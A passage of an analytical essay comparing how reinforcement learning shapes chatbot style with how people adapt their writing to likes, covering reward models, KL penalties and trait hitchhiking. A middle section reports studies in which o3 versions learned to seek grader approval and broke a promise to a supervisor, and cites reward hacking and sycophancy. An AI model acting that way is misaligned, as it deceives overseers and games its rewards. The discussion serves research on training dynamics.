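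But the result depends on what counts as a member. Ben's possible posts are also a population, and if he starts to write like Ana, some of them become more likely. We can use the equation to describe that as selection too. The study of human groups likewise divides selection into a part between groups and a part within them. So the accounting shows that "the group became more alike" and "the model became more uniform" can refer to different things, even when the averages move by the same amount, but it doesn't prove that people and models learn differently.

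The difference between one model narrowing and many writers converging may hardly matter to readers. If millions of people get their replies from one model, its narrowing makes millions of texts more alike. Several companies' models, trained partly on one another's popular outputs, would be a closer match for a community. If their styles moved together, that would be convergence between writers. But these models also learn from much of the same web text, which could make them alike even if none of them learned from another.

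### From a few reactions to a score for every reply

Users give Meta's assistant hearts so rarely that an author who got likes at that rate would have little to learn from. But the reward model scores every reply generated in training, including replies in conversations where no user would have thought of clicking the heart. This is how the assistant could come to answer a greeting with "bye", a habit that got hearts at the end of chats.

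People also generalize from rare reactions. People who post guess how readers will respond before anyone has seen the post, and they can guess badly, like the Twitter readers who overestimated how outraged others were. The more important difference is that Ana's readers keep responding to what she actually writes, which can correct her mistakes, while a reward model often stays the same through a stretch of training. Until the developers update the reward model, training pushes the chatbot toward whatever that model scores too highly.

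Training on a score can also spread traits that merely accompany approval. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. They simulated it with 512 prompts and 16 possible replies to each. A reply's quality determined its chance of a reward, and some replies also had a trait that did not affect the reward. Training spread the trait when it was more common among good replies and reduced it when it was more common among bad ones. A trait that none of the replies had could not spread, even if it would have correlated with quality. The researchers compare hitchhiking to the results of a Soviet geneticist's experiment with silver foxes, which he bred only for tameness but which also developed floppy ears and spotted coats.

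Their experiment with a real language model is a less clear example. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with somebody's suggested answer added, and rewarded only correct answers. The suggestions were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the setting, with three training runs per setting.

| Suggestions right during training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong suggestion |
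|---|---|
| 10% or 25% | None |
| 50% | One of three |
| 75% | Two of three |
| 90% | Two of three |

Each question had four options, so a suggestion that is right 25 percent of the time is no better than a guess. The habit of deferring appeared only where it earned more reward, whereas the fox's ears did nothing to make it tame. People take the same shortcut when they rely on a group's answers to a hard question. In this respect the model is more like a person than the word "hitchhiking" suggests, although most people would probably stop deferring on sums they could easily do. The same kind of model got 99 percent of the test questions right when it was trained without suggestions.

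### Habit and the KL penalty

Habit limits how much people change in response to likes, and developers use a KL penalty to limit how much a model changes in training. But the penalty pulls the model toward a fixed reference, while habit pulls people toward their own recent behavior.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives where the penalty stops a simplified model. The calculation uses log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by one minus that probability:

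final log-odds = starting log-odds + reward / KL weight

Suppose 10 percent of a chatbot's replies are effusive, an effusive reply earns an extra reward of 1, and the KL weight is 1. Training raises the log-odds of an effusive reply from −2.2 to −1.2, so 23 percent of replies become effusive. More training doesn't change that share.

A developer could imitate habit by making the newly trained model the reference for the next round. The log-odds would then rise by 1 every round.

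| Rounds | Fixed reference (%) | Reference updated each round (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 23 | 23 |
| 2 | 23 | 45 |
| 3 | 23 | 69 |
| 5 | 23 | 94 |

A brake of this second kind slows the change but doesn't limit how far it goes. If habits of style work like habits of posting, a person could drift further in the long run than a model with a fixed reference. The third premise would then overstate how far the model converges.

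People may also have a fixed reference that limits how far their style drifts. In the earlier model of authors who adapt to an AI, each author's preferred style works much like one. The evidence on habit concerns how often people post, so it can't settle whether their style has a fixed reference. Companies don't always keep a chatbot's reference fixed either. If a company trains each new version from the last and measures drift from there, the reference changes with each version.

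### Learning a style or seeking approval

A model rewarded for effusive replies may learn to be effusive, or it could learn the more general strategy of working out what its judges like and supplying it. As long as the judges like effusive replies, the model behaves the same either way. If it learns that they now prefer plain replies, it will switch if it has learned to seek approval and stay effusive if it has learned only the style.

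Some evidence supports the simpler possibility. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a model's internal features during reinforcement learning on mathematics. The changes were small and concentrated in a handful of features that represent the format of an answer, not the content of the problem. Strengthening just those features in the original model recovered most of the gain in accuracy, so much of what the model learned was apparently how to lay out an answer.

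*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of the more general kind of learning. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (whatever scores its outputs) and bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

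The researchers wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, and fine-tuned copies of each version on them. In one set, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones. In the other set, the preferences were swapped. Python treats both the same way, so the choice is purely stylistic. If the copies' code matches the grader's supposed preference in both cases, the model follows the grader rather than users.

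The researchers had to set two parties against each other because in earlier tests with documents about only one party, models had tended to assume that the others wanted the same thing. The researchers also tested two other coding habits and added OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law as parties.

On average across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they had not just become more responsive to documents in general. The pattern also held in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

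| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behavior depend on what it expects a grader to reward. It is weaker evidence about chatbots trained on thumbs-up clicks, because it comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, with an automatic code grader. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might use rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training.

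In a small course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and also did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that such a result can be hard to interpret, since the model may not have absorbed the documents. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every reinforcement learning run produces reward-seeking.

The variety of the training tasks may help explain when reward-seeking appears. Effusive language earns approval only in certain conversations, whereas working out what the grader wants helps on almost every task. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking that starts out very rare can still become dominant if training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so researchers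 can test arguments like this one quantitatively. If the argument is right, training on hearts from casual chats should mostly teach a style, while training on many tasks with different graders is more likely to teach a model to look for approval.

Reward-seeking is also different from reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of an AI-controlled boat that spun around to collect reward. The boat was reward hacking, but it wasn't seeking reward because it had no concept of one. A model that decides not to cheat on a programming test because a grader might catch it is seeking reward without hacking. The repeated goodbyes of Meta's assistant look more like the boat's behavior, since a model that had worked out what makes people give hearts would be unlikely to keep saying "bye" to someone typing gibberish.

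If chatbots become reward-seeking, they will be more like people in one way. Accommodation theory describes speakers who adjust to what they believe will win approval, and the late version of o3 did roughly that with its quotation marks. But such a model wouldn't settle on one amplified style, because it would write effusively for a judge who seemed to like that and tersely for one who didn't.

### Adapting within a conversation

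Chatbots already adjust to the person they are talking to, without any training on that person's reactions. Blevins and colleagues had models continue everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews. In 30 of the 48 combinations of model and dialogue collection, the models matched the length of the previous turn significantly better than the original human replies did. In 38 of them, the models reused more of the previous turn's words than the human replies did.

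This resembles accommodation but probably has a different cause. The researchers suspect that it comes from pretraining on whole documents, many by a single author, which usually continue in the style they begin in. Models also seemed to keep track of which speaker they were playing, since on most measures their first reply resembled that speaker's earlier turns more than the other speaker's.

Some of the matching occurs without adaptation. The largest pretrained Llama model used words such as *some* less often than people did, whether or not the previous turn contained one. Most turns contain no such word, so leaving these words out automatically raises the matching score.

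Models further trained to follow instructions generally converged less on the conversation than pretrained ones, though they repeated more names. In the largest Gemma model, this was partly due to a habit of using extra conjunctions. It used more than the human reply in 47 percent of turns and more than its pretrained version in 59 percent. A chatbot with a strong trained style may be less able to match the person it is talking to, whereas someone who converges on a forum's style will usually match its members better too.

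The two kinds of adaptation could also reinforce each other. If users tend to like replies that sound like their own writing, then rewarding those replies would teach a model to match each user's style. Its replies to different people would become less alike, even though it had been trained on what users amplified.

### A model as an author with an audience

The analogy holds when the model is compared to an author who responds to likes, or to a forum where people take up the better-liked form more readily. Some mathematics supports this version. For a feature that a text either has or lacks, the selection part of the Price equation reduces to the formula that Shapira and colleagues derived for features such as sycophancy. The approval term in the formula for human groups has the same form, since both multiply *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the feature's share, by a measure of how much better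 texts with the feature do. The model's formula has no separate term for conformity, but raters who prefer familiar wording can introduce a similar effect through the reward.

On this narrower analogy, a feature spreads in a chatbot if it already appears in some outputs, if users approve more of outputs that have it, and if neither the penalty nor the developers hold it back. This doesn't require anyone to repost anything, or reposting to change people. The comparison is little help in predicting how far the change will go, because that depends on the strength of the training, a setting people don't have. It also gives no reason to expect a chatbot to use a style less once the style is everywhere, unless its users tire of it first.
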